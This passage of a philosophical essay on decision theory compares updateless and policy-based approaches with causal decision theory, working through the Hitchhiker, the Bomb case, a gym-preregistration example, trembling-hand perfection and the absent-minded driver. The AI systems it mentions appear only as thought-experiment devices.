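Carlsmith nevertheless thinks it is sensible to pay the driver. In the desert, he would gladly strap a bomb to his arm that would go off in the city if he kept the money. Everyone agrees that the bomb would be worth having. He asks why one shouldn't then learn to pay without it, so that survival doesn't depend on having a bomb available. To keep gratitude and promise-keeping from influencing the answer, he suggests replacing the driver with a mean, unconscious AI system that wants the passenger to burn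 the money and destroys itself before she reaches the cash machine.

He also argues that one-boxers cannot easily rely on Guaranteed Payoffs. A one-boxer has to reject the advice of the friend who can see into the opaque box and recommends taking both. If she would take both once somebody opened the opaque box, she needs to explain why seeing the contents changes what she should do, given that she would make the same choice whatever she saw.

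Part of the dispute may be verbal. Both sides think it is good to be someone who pays and rational to commit oneself to paying. Carlsmith suspects that they disagree only about whether to call the payment itself rational. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay about the theories popular on the online forum LessWrong, builds on this by proposing that agents commit themselves now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The essay calls this "the great commitment". An agent who has made it pays the driver out of loyalty to her past self, and can admit that paying is irrational.

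The essay illustrates the worst consequence of ignoring known facts with an adaptation of MacAskill's Bomb case. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. If she takes the right-hand box, she will spend hours cleaning up glitter. The left-hand box contains a live bomb that will burn her to death. A long-dead predictor put it there because he predicted that, on seeing a bomb, she would take the right-hand box. Otherwise he would have left the box empty, and he makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. Before the prediction, a policy of taking the left-hand box carries only a minute risk of death and almost certainly avoids the cleaning. Under functional decision theory, she should therefore take the left-hand box even though she can see the bomb. The same is true under PCDT behind the veil, if her policy influenced the prediction. According to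 the essay, MacAskill regards the case as decisive against functional decision theory, and Schwarz calls the recommendation insane.

A defender can say that almost nobody with this policy ever sees a bomb. That is a good reason to want the policy beforehand, but it is little help to someone who is already looking at the bomb. Ignoring one's evidence seems sensible in the Hitchhiker partly because the agent loses only $1,000 by doing so, and her policy has saved her life.

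It is also unclear how much an agent should ignore. Carlsmith asks how far back she should rewind her knowledge, and whether she should consult her childhood beliefs, which may have included a religion she has since rejected. Rewinding to an earlier time doesn't always work. The benefactor explains his game only after the toss, so the agent never knew the rules without knowing the result. Barnett's veil has to hide the result from her but not the rules, even though she learned both after her policy began.

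### The receipt in the drawer

Barnett doesn't return to the gym case after introducing the veil, but one can apply the rule to it. Suppose the agent has had the same policy since before 2017. Whether she preregistered was settled after her policy began and before her present choice, so it falls behind the veil. The probability in the formula therefore has to be the credence she would have without any evidence about what she did with the form, rather than her credence on New Year's Day, which reflects her memories and anything she has found since.

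Suppose that earlier credence is 0.7, perhaps because she sends in about seven of every ten free forms she gets. Signing is then worth 100 × 0.7 − 50 = $20. The gym checks its files and tells her that it never received a form from her. Signing is still worth $20 behind the veil, so she signs, pays the full $600, and takes a certain loss of $50.

If her earlier credence is 0.3, signing has an expected value of −$20. On New Year's morning she finds the receipt for her form, which shows that she has the discount and would certainly gain $50 by signing. But the veil also excludes the receipt, so she refuses to sign.

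This undermines Barnett's answer to the original objection. He wanted the agent's decision to depend on how likely she thinks it is that she preregistered, and coarse policies with no arrow from the policy to the form seemed to secure that. But once the veil is in place, her decision depends on a probability she no longer assigns. Barnett also claims that PCDT has an advantage over Meacham's theory because it uses the agent's current credences rather than her initial ones. The veil removes most of that advantage for someone who has had the same policy all her adult life.

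Judged in advance, the veil benefits the hitchhiker but not this agent. Suppose she is sure to learn by New Year's Day whether she sent the form. The table gives the value of three ways of responding, calculated from her credence before she learns anything.

| Credence before any evidence | Sign whatever she learns | Refuse whatever she learns | Sign only if she learns that she sent the form |
|---|---|---|---|
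| 0.7 | $20 | $0 | $35 |
| 0.3 | −$20 | $0 | $15 |

If she follows the veil, she signs whatever she learns when her credence is 0.7 and refuses whatever she learns when it is 0.3. Either policy is worth $15 less than using the evidence. Nobody would commit herself in advance to ignoring the receipt, so the bomb on Carlsmith's arm and the great commitment give her no reason to ignore it.

The usual motivation for ignoring evidence also supports letting the gym agent use the receipt. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a theory that ranks policies without updating on later observations. It presents the theory as a cure for dynamic inconsistency, or wanting different things at different times. For example, someone may much prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, but be indifferent between them once the first payment is only a week away. The hitchhiker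 has a similar conflict, since in the desert she wants her later self to pay and in the city she would rather not. The gym agent has no such conflict until the veil creates one, because in 2017 she would want her later self to use the receipt, and in 2018 she would want to use it.

She would therefore have reason to give up the veil, or at least this application of it. People who work on updateless theories care about stability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) looks for conditions under which agents keep their properties over time, and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory. An agent with Barnett's rule would want to keep it before a drive through the desert but would pay up to $15 to suspend it at the gym.

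### Starting the policy later

The simplest repair is to have the agent's policy begin on New Year's morning. The form then comes before the policy, so the veil doesn't cover it. She may use the letter or the receipt, and she gets the right answer in both examples.

If this repair is applied to every case, however, the agent no longer pays in the Hitchhiker case. If her policy begins when she reaches the cash machine, she takes her earlier rescue as given and keeps the money. The driver can predict this, and so doesn't stop for her.

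Barnett dates policies by when something first implemented the agent's decision procedure. That would get both cases right, but only for a few people. An agent who adopted PCDT in November, after the deadline for the form, and broke down in the desert in December could use her receipt and would also pay the driver. But an agent who adopted it in September, before sending the form, would have to ignore her receipt. It would be bizarre if two people with identical receipts had to make opposite decisions because one of them had adopted PCDT two months earlier. A theorist could choose a different date for each problem, late for the gym and early for the desert, but she would need a reason, and the only obvious one is that the driver is making a prediction and the gym isn't.

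### Making the evidence part of the problem

Another repair leaves the veil unchanged but lets the policy the agent chooses depend on what she observes. Barnett says in a footnote that a decision problem's specification includes the content of the agent's observations. If so, "New Year's Day, with a letter saying there is no form" and "New Year's Day, with a receipt" are different problems, and a policy can prescribe refusing in the first and signing in the second.

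The agent whose earlier credence was 0.7 and who has the letter is comparing policies that differ only in what she does on reading such a letter. She would read one only if she hadn't sent the form, and behind the veil the chance that she hadn't is 0.3. A policy of signing is therefore worth 0.3 × $50 = $15 less than a policy of refusing, so she refuses. For the agent with the receipt, whose earlier credence was 0.3, signing is worth 0.3 × $50 = $15 more than refusing, so she signs. Both verdicts hold for any earlier credence between 0 and 1.

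The Hitchhiker verdict is also unchanged. The agent's problem is now "in the city, after a rescue", and the driver was trying to detect her policy for that problem, so being someone who would pay there still gets her the ride. She also still pays the Curious Benefactor, for the same reason as before.

The repair requires changing Barnett's formal theory. He stipulates that an agent whose policy is to do a in problem D is certain to do a. She should instead be certain to do a if she faces D. The graph for the gym also needs arrows from the form to the evidence and from the evidence to her act. Barnett already makes a similar allowance for the Curious Benefactor. If the coin lands heads, he credits the full $1,000,000 to an agent who would have paid, and doesn't subtract $5, because nobody asks her for the $5.

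This is also closer to what defenders of updatelessness usually mean. The discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, another LessWrong essay, distinguishes being scared to learn something from deciding in advance whether an act should depend on it. An agent who decides in advance will let her act depend on the receipt, since doing so can only help her. Barnett's rule gives absurd results in the gym case because neither of his two coarse policies, "sign" and "refuse", lets her do this.

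### Lifting the veil where nobody is predicting

A theorist who would rather not change the policies can restrict the veil, for example by keeping a fact behind it only if someone's earlier behavior depended on what the agent would do after learning that fact. The driver's decision depended on what the agent would do once she was in the city, so she ignores her rescue and pays. Nobody at the gym considered what she would do if she found a receipt, so she may use it.

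A reader's comment on Demski's *Coherent Care* illustrates the idea with transparent boxes. If the agent sees both boxes full, she should take only the large one, but if she sees the large one empty, she should take both, because she is "off the path of prediction". This is right if the predictor considered only what she would do on seeing the million in the large box, since her behavior in front of an empty box would have had no effect on anyone.

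The same restriction keeps the result of the Curious Benefactor's coin toss behind the veil, because his prize depends on what the agent would do after learning that the coin had landed tails. Someone who thinks she should keep her $5 could instead hide only the effects of her policy. The rescue is one of those effects but the coin toss isn't, so she pays the driver and refuses the benefactor. This seems to suit Barnett, since it uses the causal distinction his theory already relies on and lets him avoid an unwelcome conclusion that he admits he can't argue for. The drawback is that she no longer always does what she would have bound herself to do. Before the toss, she would have been willing to pay a great deal for a contract forcing her to hand over the $5.

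Hiding only the effects of her policy also makes the verdict in the gym case depend on there being no arrow from her policy to the form. Suppose there were one, so that signers had a 0.6 chance of having sent the form and signing was worth $10. The form would then be an effect of her policy and go back behind the veil, and she would sign even after getting the gym's letter. Making the evidence part of the problem avoids this, because a policy of signing after such a letter does nothing for her in the cases where she sent the form, unless that policy also made her more likely to send it. That kind of influence would be much stranger, and the restriction based on what other people predicted lets her use the letter without anyone first ruling it out.

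Of these repairs, only starting her policy after the prediction helps the person looking at the bomb. The bomb is an effect of her policy, because the predictor put it there based on what he thought she would do on seeing it. Anyone who finds the Bomb verdict intolerable has to either give up some of the reasoning that gets the hitchhiker home or explain why that reasoning should stop applying when the agent's loss is large enough.

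### Updating in part

Recent work on updateless theories looks for a way to let an agent use some, but not all, of her evidence to revise the probabilities by which she ranks policies. According to LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an entry last revised in May 2026, updateless decision theory works well in clearly defined problems that the agent's starting credences made probable, but it "in some senses, does not learn". In the Curious Benefactor example, a single coin toss determines whether the benefactor gives the agent $1,000,000 every day (heads) or asks her for $5 every day (tails). Ten years after the coin lands tails, she is still paying, because she gives heads the same weight as she did at the start. Open-minded versions of the theory let some of her probabilities change without having her condition on everything she sees.

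Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, makes this idea precise using John Nash's bargaining rule. Each party has a fallback, which is what it gets without an agreement, and the rule selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. In Demski's version, the parties are hypotheses into which the agent divides her starting credences, and the fallback is the policy she would follow if she updated in the ordinary way.

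Under this proposal, whether the agent pays in the Curious Benefactor depends on how she divides her credences. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the fallback is to refuse, which is worth nothing on either. Paying would gain $1,000,000 on heads but lose $5 on tails, and no bargain can leave a party below its fallback, so she refuses. If there is a single hypothesis on which the coin is fair, paying gains $499,997.50 on average, so she pays. The disagreement about the coin therefore becomes a disagreement about what counts as one hypothesis.

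In the gym example, the division makes no difference. If she will learn whether she sent the form, the fallback policy is to sign if she did and refuse if she didn't. This policy earns her $50 in the first case and nothing in the second, and no policy for New Year's Day does better in either. A bargain could improve on it only if her behavior in one case affected her payoff in the other, as it does when the benefactor decides whether to award his prize. But the gym charges her based on whether it has her form, regardless of what she would have done if the letter had said something else.

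## Policies that allow for mistakes

Fine policies recommend signing at every value of p only if we assume, as Barnett's critic does, that the agent has certainly followed her policy. A policy-based theorist can keep the fine policies and drop this assumption. She then asks how good it would be for the agent to have a policy, allowing for the chance that the agent has failed to follow it.

### Reliability instead of compliance

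Let r be the agent's reliability, the chance that she sent in the form if her policy told her to. Suppose that nobody sends in a form by accident. Neither Barnett nor Meacham works out this version of the case, but it changes only one of the four values.

| Policy | Value if she follows it perfectly | Value with reliability r |
|---|---|---|
| Preregister and sign | $50 | $(100r − 50) |
| Preregister and refuse | $0 | $0 |
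| Don't preregister, but sign | −$50 | −$50 |
| Don't preregister, and refuse | $0 | $0 |

If r is 0.9, preregistering and signing is worth $40 and is the best policy. If r is 0.3, it is worth −$20, and a policy of refusing is better. The best policy includes signing only when r is at least 0.5. (Below that, it doesn't matter whether the policy also includes preregistering, since the form is free and she won't use the discount.) She still chooses among policies that cover both years and does what the best one assigns to today, but that may now be refusing.

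The same adjustment works for future steps. Under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, an alcoholic should go to her local bar because the best strategy is to go and not drink. Suppose a sober evening there is worth $20 to her, an evening of drinking costs her $80, and she would stay sober with probability r. If we allow for the chance that she drinks, going is worth 20r − 80(1 − r), or $(100r − 80), so she should stay at home unless r is at least 0.8.

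### A confirmation email

So far the policy has a single instruction for New Year's Day, but its instructions can also depend on the evidence, as they did with the gym's letter and the receipt. Suppose the gym emails a confirmation to everyone who preregisters, 80% of these emails arrive, and nobody else gets one. Her policy can now have one instruction for New Year's Day if she has received an email and another if she hasn't. The table shows the value of each combination, assuming the policy also included an instruction to send the form.

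| Instruction for New Year's Day | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign with or without an email | $20 | $40 |
| Sign only with an email | $28 | $36 |
| Sign only without an email | −$8 | $4 |
| Refuse with or without an email | $0 | $0 |

When r is 0.7, there is a 0.56 chance that she sent the form and has an email. Signing in that case earns $50, which adds $28 to a policy's value. There is a 0.14 chance that she sent the form but the email went astray, and a 0.3 chance that she never sent it. Signing without an email gains $50 if she sent the form and loses $50 if she didn't, which reduces a policy's value by $8. The best policy is therefore to sign only with an email.

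Now consider an act-based agent who has the same reliability and finds no email. Her credence that she sent the form is

0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.3) = 7/22

or about 0.32. On that credence, signing has an expected loss of about $18, so she refuses as well.

When r is 0.9, a missing email is more likely to be the email system's fault than hers. The chance that she sent the form and got no email is 0.18, and the chance that she didn't send it is 0.1, so without an email her credence that she sent it is 9/14, or about 0.64. Signing then has an expected gain of about $14, and the best policy is also to sign. The advice changes when r is 5/6.

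An agent who assumes perfect compliance would blame the email system whenever an email was missing. She values always signing at $50 and signing only with an email at $40, because she is certain that she sent the form and so expects the second policy to waste her discount one time in five.

### Why the two methods agree

The policy and the act-based calculation give the same advice at both values of r, and one can prove that they will do so for any r and any kind of evidence, on one condition. Let f be the part of the policy that deals with New Year's Day. It assigns an act, f(e), to each piece of evidence e that she might have by then. The value of the policy is

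V(f) = Σ P(e) × (value of doing f(e), given e)

where the sum runs over the possible pieces of evidence. The chance of getting evidence e is

P(e) = r × P(e | sent) + (1 − r) × P(e | not sent)

and her credence that she sent the form, once she has that evidence, is

p(e) = r × P(e | sent) ÷ P(e)

Given e, refusing is worth $0 and signing is worth $(100p(e) − 50).

Each term of the sum contains one instruction, and changing it doesn't affect the other terms, so she can find the best policy by choosing the best act for each piece of evidence separately. P(e) only scales its term, so it doesn't affect which act is best. The best policy is to sign when p(e) is above 0.5 and refuse when it is below, which is also what CDT recommends to someone whose credence is p(e). The argument doesn't depend on the gym's prices. It also gives her a policy-based reason to use what she finds in her inbox, which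 she would have to disregard behind Barnett's veil of ignorance.

Soares and Fallenstein say that conditioning on observation is "usually the best policy", though they don't prove it. Game theorists rely on much the same fact. Van Damme says in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (1991) that a strategy optimal in advance is also optimal in every situation with a positive probability of arising.

The condition requires P(e) and p(e) to stay the same when the instructions for New Year's Day change. The chance that she sent the form can depend on what her policy said about the form, but neither that chance nor the chance of getting an email can depend on what her policy says about signing.

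Newcomb's problem violates this condition, as the version with transparent boxes shows most clearly. Suppose that the predictor is 99% accurate about whether the agent would leave the $1,000 if she saw the million, and that she will take the $1,000 if the large box is empty. A policy of leaving it when she sees the million is worth

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

and a policy of taking everything is worth

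0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

If she changes the instruction for seeing the million from "leave the $1,000" to "take everything", the payoff in that term rises by $1,000, but the chance of seeing the million falls from 0.99 to 0.01. An agent who has already seen the money and treats the chance as fixed considers only the extra $1,000. The proof doesn't apply to her, so leaving the $1,000 can still be the right choice under the theory. Allowing for past mistakes makes no difference here either, because neither policy includes an earlier act that she might have failed to carry out.

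The condition can also fail in the gym example. Van Damme describes a suggestion by the economist Roger Myerson that people try harder to avoid more harmful mistakes. If the agent is going to sign with or without an email, forgetting the form costs her $100, because it turns a $50 gain into a $50 loss. If she is going to sign only with an email, forgetting the form costs her $40 on average. So she might be more careful with the form in the first case. Suppose she remembers it with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. Always signing is then worth $30, and signing only with an email is worth $28.

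The best policy now tells her to sign without an email, even though her credence that she sent the form would be only 4/9 and she would expect to lose about $6. An act-based agent would refuse to sign. A one-boxer should probably accept this result, as she should when the agent filled in the form because she expected to sign even if she forgot having done so. However, few people plan that far ahead when they fill in a gym form.

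### Evidence that perfect compliance rules out

Suppose a theorist insists on perfect compliance, so that r is 1, but lets policies respond to evidence. The gym, which is never wrong about this, writes to say that it has no form from the agent. If she had followed her policy, she could never have received the letter. A policy of signing despite the letter and a policy of refusing because of it differ only in a situation that has no chance of arising, so both are worth $50. The theory permits her to sign but doesn't require it.

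This weakens the objection only slightly. A theory shouldn't even permit her to pay $600 for something worth $550 when she can walk away. The tie also arises only when the evidence is conclusive. A faint memory or a missing email is not conclusive, since she could easily have either after sending the form, and on such evidence a theory that sets r at 1 still requires her to sign.

Game theorists ran into a similar difficulty with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only her own. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, give a typical example (names added here). Ann can end the game at once, which gives her 2 and Bob 5, or she can let Bob move. If Bob moves, he can either give Ann 4 and himself 1 or give them both nothing. Suppose that Ann ends the game and that Bob's strategy is to give them both nothing if he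 moves. This is a Nash equilibrium. Ann does best to stop, given what Bob would do, and Bob loses nothing by his strategy because he never has to move. But if Ann did let him move, he would be foolish to carry it out.

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, introduced what is now called trembling-hand perfection to exclude equilibria of this kind. He supposed that at every decision point the player has a small chance of making a mistake, which could lead to any of the available choices. Every situation in the game then has some chance of arising, so making a foolish choice in any of them lowers the player's expected payoff. Selten keeps only the equilibria that are approached by equilibria of the game with mistakes as the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero. Van Damme quotes him as treating complete rationality "as a limiting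 case of incomplete rationality". In the example, if there is a chance ε that Ann lets Bob move by accident, choosing the outcome that gives him 1 is worth ε more to him than choosing the one that gives him nothing. So he chooses it, and Ann, foreseeing this, lets him move on purpose.

The same method breaks the tie at the gym. Let ε be the chance that the agent fails to send the form. Signing in spite of the letter is worth

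(1 − ε) × $50 − ε × $50 = $(50 − 100ε)

while refusing because of it is worth

(1 − ε) × $50 = $(50 − 50ε)

Refusing is better by $50ε. This advantage shrinks as ε does, but it remains as long as there is any chance of a mistake, so refusing is the only choice that remains best as ε approaches zero. The woman in Parfit's armed robbery who survives without taking the drug is in a similar position. If there was ever any chance that she wouldn't take it, the best policy includes recording the license plate if she hasn't taken it.

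Hillas and Kohlberg don't think that a theory of equilibrium has to bring in mistakes. One alternative they discuss is admissibility, the principle that a rational player never chooses a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if it never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. Signing despite the letter is dominated, because it does as well as refusing if the agent sent the form, since then no letter comes, and worse if she didn't. Theorists can therefore break the tie without estimating how often people forget forms, provided they allow that the agent might have forgotten hers.

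### Why vanishing errors aren't enough

Neither method helps the agent who has no letter and no email. Signing is better if she sent the form and refusing is better if she didn't, so neither option dominates the other. With a chance ε of a mistake, preregistering and signing is worth $(50 − 100ε), which is positive as long as ε is below 0.5. She therefore still signs as ε shrinks to zero, even if her actual credence that she sent the form is 0.2. The same happens if she was expecting an email and didn't get one, since signing is then better whenever ε is below 1/6.

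The 0.5 threshold comes from comparing two substantial probabilities, and Selten's method shrinks one of them to zero. That is reasonable for Selten, who wanted to know what perfectly rational players would do and used mistakes to make sense of situations such players would never reach. But the gym agent wants to know what to do when she may well have made a mistake.

Even the verdict about the letter depends on the gym never making mistakes. Suppose that a clerk occasionally sends the letter to people whose forms are on file, and that these people still get the discount. If the clerk does this with probability δ, signing after a letter is better when (1 − ε) × δ is greater than ε. When both probabilities shrink to zero, the answer depends on which one shrinks faster. Selten's definition requires only that some pattern of shrinking mistakes support a strategy, so if the clerk counts as another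 player who can make mistakes, it permits her either to sign or to refuse. Actual error rates would settle the matter. If she forgets one form in ten and the clerk makes a mistake about one person in a hundred, her credence that her form is on file is about 0.08 after she gets the letter, and she should refuse.

In 1981, Rosenthal proposed that when every player in a game can see all the earlier moves, players should treat the game the way they would treat a decision problem with a single decision maker. A player would assign a subjective probability to each choice that might follow, then reason backwards from the end. The reliability r is also a subjective probability, but of a choice that the agent herself has already made.

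One also can't assume that general results about perfect equilibria carry over to the gym case. Van Damme considers only games with perfect recall, in which, as Hillas and Kohlberg explain, players remember everything they once knew, including their own past moves. The gym agent has forgotten her past move. Hillas and Kvasov (2018) argue that the original definitions of two concepts closely related to Selten's are inappropriate without perfect recall. The calculations for the gym don't depend on any of these definitions, since they only compare the expected values of a few policies.

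### Where the reliability comes from

The obvious way to estimate r is from the agent's record. If she sends in about seven of every ten free forms that she means to send, r is about 0.7. However, her record may not accurately reflect how likely she was to send one in 2017.

Suppose she thinks there is a 0.5 chance that she was already following her present policy when the form was due. If she was, the chance that she sent it is 0.8. If she wasn't, she was ignoring most offers of this kind, and the chance is 0.1. Her credence that she sent the form is therefore

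0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

and signing has an expected loss of $5. But if r is the reliability of people whose policy tells them to preregister, it is 0.8, and preregistering and signing seems to be worth $30. A theorist who uses 0.8 has given up perfect compliance and still has a version of the original problem, because she is assuming that the agent had the right policy last year.

The relevant chance that the agent sent the form in 2017 is 0.45, given everything she knows about who she was. Some policy-based theorists may want to use 0.8 instead, because by Barnett's reasoning about one-boxing, an agent who chooses a policy of preregistering and signing would also choose to have had that policy in 2017, and so to have been someone with a 0.8 chance of sending the form. To get the right answer, these theorists have to say that today's choice doesn't affect which policy she was following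 then.

If r is understood in this way and there is no further evidence, r is the same as p. The calculation is then Barnett's calculation with coarse policies, and the instruction to preregister doesn't affect the decision about signing. The theorist has also given up the idea that an agent should do today's part of the best course of action because that course is best. But she no longer needs Barnett's claim that an uncertain agent can't have fine policies, and her advice doesn't suddenly reverse when p reaches zero.

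### When past and present errors share a cause

The calculations so far allow for a mistake last year but assume that the agent will do whatever she decides today. She might slip today as well, for instance by signing out of habit when she has decided to refuse. Suppose there is a chance m, below 0.5, that she does the opposite of what she decides, and that this has nothing to do with whether she sent the form. Deciding to sign is then better than deciding to refuse by

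(1 − 2m) × $(100r − 50)

This is positive when r is above 0.5 and negative when r is below it, so the threshold stays where it was.

Selten also assumes that mistakes at different points are independent. Van Damme reports an objection from Ken Binmore and others that in some settings it is more natural to expect mistakes to be correlated. For example, someone who forgot a free form because she is disorganized may well be disorganized today. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* accepts that it is logically consistent to attribute irrational moves to the trembles of otherwise rational players, but questions whether this plausibly describes how people behave.

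A shared cause can move the threshold. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be clear-headed or scatterbrained, and has been the same since 2017. If she is clear-headed, there is a 0.8 chance that she sent the form, and she does what she decides. If she is scatterbrained, there is a 0.1 chance that she sent it, and she ends up signing half the time whatever she decides. Her overall credence that she sent the form is 0.45, which seems to favor refusing. But the value of deciding to sign is

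0.5 × $30 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (−$40) = $5

and the value of deciding to refuse is

0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (−$40) = −$10

She should decide to sign, because her decision makes a difference only if she is clear-headed, and in that case she probably sent the form. Causal decision theorists can agree if they treat deciding to sign, rather than signing, as the agent's option.

This is different from treating signing as good news about the form. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent is almost certain to choose the worse of two acts and will choose the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. If the agent evaluates the better act by supposing that it has performed it, it concludes that it must have been damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset, so the better act may look worse. Similarly, if the gym agent always decided to refuse, she would sign only when she was scatterbrained, and her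 signature would be evidence that she hadn't sent the form. But she can learn from this only what an accidental signature would mean, not what would happen if she decided to sign.

A past mistake can also be a reason to distrust what one will do next. Van Damme discusses a common criticism of theories that require players to expect rational behavior from someone who has just behaved irrationally. If the agent learns from the gym's infallible letter that she never sent the form, her credence that she is scatterbrained rises from 0.5 to 9/11 (about 0.82). She should still decide to refuse, because signing would now certainly lose her $50. But she has about a 0.41 chance of signing anyway, which makes her expected loss about $20, so leaving her bank card at home would be worth up to that much to her.

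## Treating the earlier self as another player

The gym agent cannot change what she did last year, just as she cannot change what a stranger did. Some decision theorists take this comparison literally and treat a person who acts at different times as several players with the same interests. The gym case then becomes a two-player game in which last year's self decides whether to send the form, and this year's self, not knowing what last year's self did, decides whether to sign.

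| | This year's self signs | This year's self refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's self preregisters | $50 | $0 |
| Last year's self doesn't | −$50 | $0 |

### Two equilibria

Preregistering and signing is a strict Nash equilibrium, since either self would make things worse by changing its choice alone. Signing without preregistering turns the $50 gain into a $50 loss, and preregistering without signing yields nothing.

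Not preregistering and refusing is also an equilibrium, but a weak one. This year's self would lose $50 by signing, but last year's self could send the form without changing the result, because the discount would go unused. It is also an equilibrium for last year's self to send the form with any probability up to 0.5 and this year's self to refuse.

A game theorist would probably prefer the strict equilibrium. It has the higher payoff, and it is the only one that is trembling-hand perfect, because sending the form is better if there is any chance that this year's self will sign by accident. But this shows only that last year's self should have sent the form. To get advice for this year's self, we must also assume that last year's self did send it, which is the compliance premise again.

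If this year's self instead takes last year's act as given, she is back to the CDT calculation and should sign when p is above 0.5. Any sensible player reasons this way when her partner may have made a mistake.

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2021) defends this attitude against an argument by Arif Ahmed. In Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance case, the agent first faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box contains $100 if a reliable predictor expected her to take it alone. She then bets on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right gains $25 if she is correct and loses $75 if she isn't, while a bet that it was wrong gains $75 if she is correct and loses $25 if she isn't.

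Schwarz's preferred form of CDT has her take one box and then bet that the prediction was right. Yet taking both boxes and betting that it was wrong would have left her $50 better off whatever the predictor expected. She would have gained $175 instead of $125 if he expected one-boxing, and lost $25 instead of $75 if he didn't.

Schwarz replies that she could never choose this better combination, because at each stage she controls only one of the two acts. Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can also make choices that are worse for both than some other combination, and it doesn't follow that either chose badly. He concludes that what would happen if she chose differently in the past or the future is irrelevant to what she should do now. By this reasoning, she can't justify signing at the gym on the ground that it would have worked out well combined with a form she may not have sent.

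### Players who forget their own moves

The gym case involves imperfect recall, since the agent has forgotten her earlier move. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe what such an agent knows by grouping the situations she can't tell apart into information sets. On New Year's Day, "I sent the form" and "I didn't" belong to the same set.

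They also consider assigning a separate player to each information set and giving all the players the same payoffs, as in the two-self game. If the agent remembers everything, dividing her this way makes no difference. A strategy is optimal if no single self, on reaching her information set, can improve on it by changing only her own act. The weak equilibrium at the gym then disappears, because this year's self would sign if she remembered the form, so last year's self would gain by sending it.

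With imperfect recall, a bad strategy can pass this test. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent makes two choices and has forgotten the first by the time she makes the second. The best strategy passes, but so does an inferior one, because improving on it requires changing both acts at once. The strategy of not preregistering and refusing passes for the same reason.

The comparison also works in the other direction. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, treat a team whose members share a goal but can't communicate as one player with a bad memory. They look for what they call CDT equilibria. In such an equilibrium, the player never expects to gain by departing from her strategy just once, on the assumption that she follows it everywhere else. If last year's self sends the form with probability x and this year's self signs with probability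 y, the gym strategy is worth

y × $(100x − 50)

and its CDT equilibria are the ones already described: preregistering and signing, and refusing with any x up to 0.5.

Tewolde and colleagues settle for CDT equilibria because finding the best strategy is computationally intractable in general. They tested several algorithms on 61 problems and found that a family called regret matching usually reached an equilibrium much faster than gradient descent. The equilibria it reached were also at least as good. But an algorithm that searches only for a CDT equilibrium could stop at refusing, which is worth nothing, and never find the strategy worth $50.

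None of this implies that the gym agent should sign at a low p. In these theories, an agent's beliefs about her past have to fit the strategy she is assessing. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest imagining someone who faces the same problem repeatedly and always follows the strategy. If the strategy includes preregistering, she is right to be certain that she has preregistered. But the gym agent's credence comes from her memory and whatever is in her desk, and considering a strategy that includes sending the form doesn't raise it.

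### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a man plans his drive home from a bar along a highway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (4), and if he misses both he will spend the night in a motel (1). At an exit he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one, so he needs a single instruction for both.

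If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability c at each intersection, his expected payoff is

c² × 1 + c(1 − c) × 4 = 4c − 3c²

which is highest when c is 2/3, where it comes to 4/3.

The puzzle starts when he reaches an intersection. If he follows this plan on many evenings, he comes to the second intersection twice for every three times he comes to the first, so his credence that he is at the first should be 3/5. Suppose he now reconsiders c for this intersection and any later one. His expected payoff is

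3/5 × (4c − 3c²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3c)

which is highest when c is 1/3. He therefore wants to abandon his plan, even though his preferences haven't changed and he always knew that he would come to an intersection. The only plan he wouldn't want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9. Judged from the bar, that plan is worth only about 1.19.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. In their view, the driver at one intersection determines only what he does there, and he knows that whatever reasoning applies there applies at the other intersection too. So he should take his behavior at the other intersection as given. If he continues there with probability 2/3, exiting now is worth

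3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

and continuing now is worth

3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* shows that 2/3 is the only probability at which they are equal. According to *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion paper by Aumann, Hart and Perry, it is true in general that the best plan is still optimal when the time comes to act.

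A LessWrong post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver* points out that the converse isn't true, because a choice can be optimal at the intersection without being the best plan. If the driver can't randomize, neither exiting nor continuing is optimal at the intersection, although continuing is the better plan. If he expects to continue at the other intersection, exiting now is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If he expects to exit there, he must be at the first intersection, where he should continue. The post recommends that he work out the best plan again at each intersection and carry it out, which is a policy-based answer.

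In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their reply to commentators, Piccione and Rubinstein object to treating the driver as independent selves. They ask why he should think that a change he makes now is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. They make a similar objection to Itzhak Gilboa's approach, which turns the problem into a game between two agents, each equally likely to reach an intersection first. That game has an additional equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, which the driver can't achieve with any plan.

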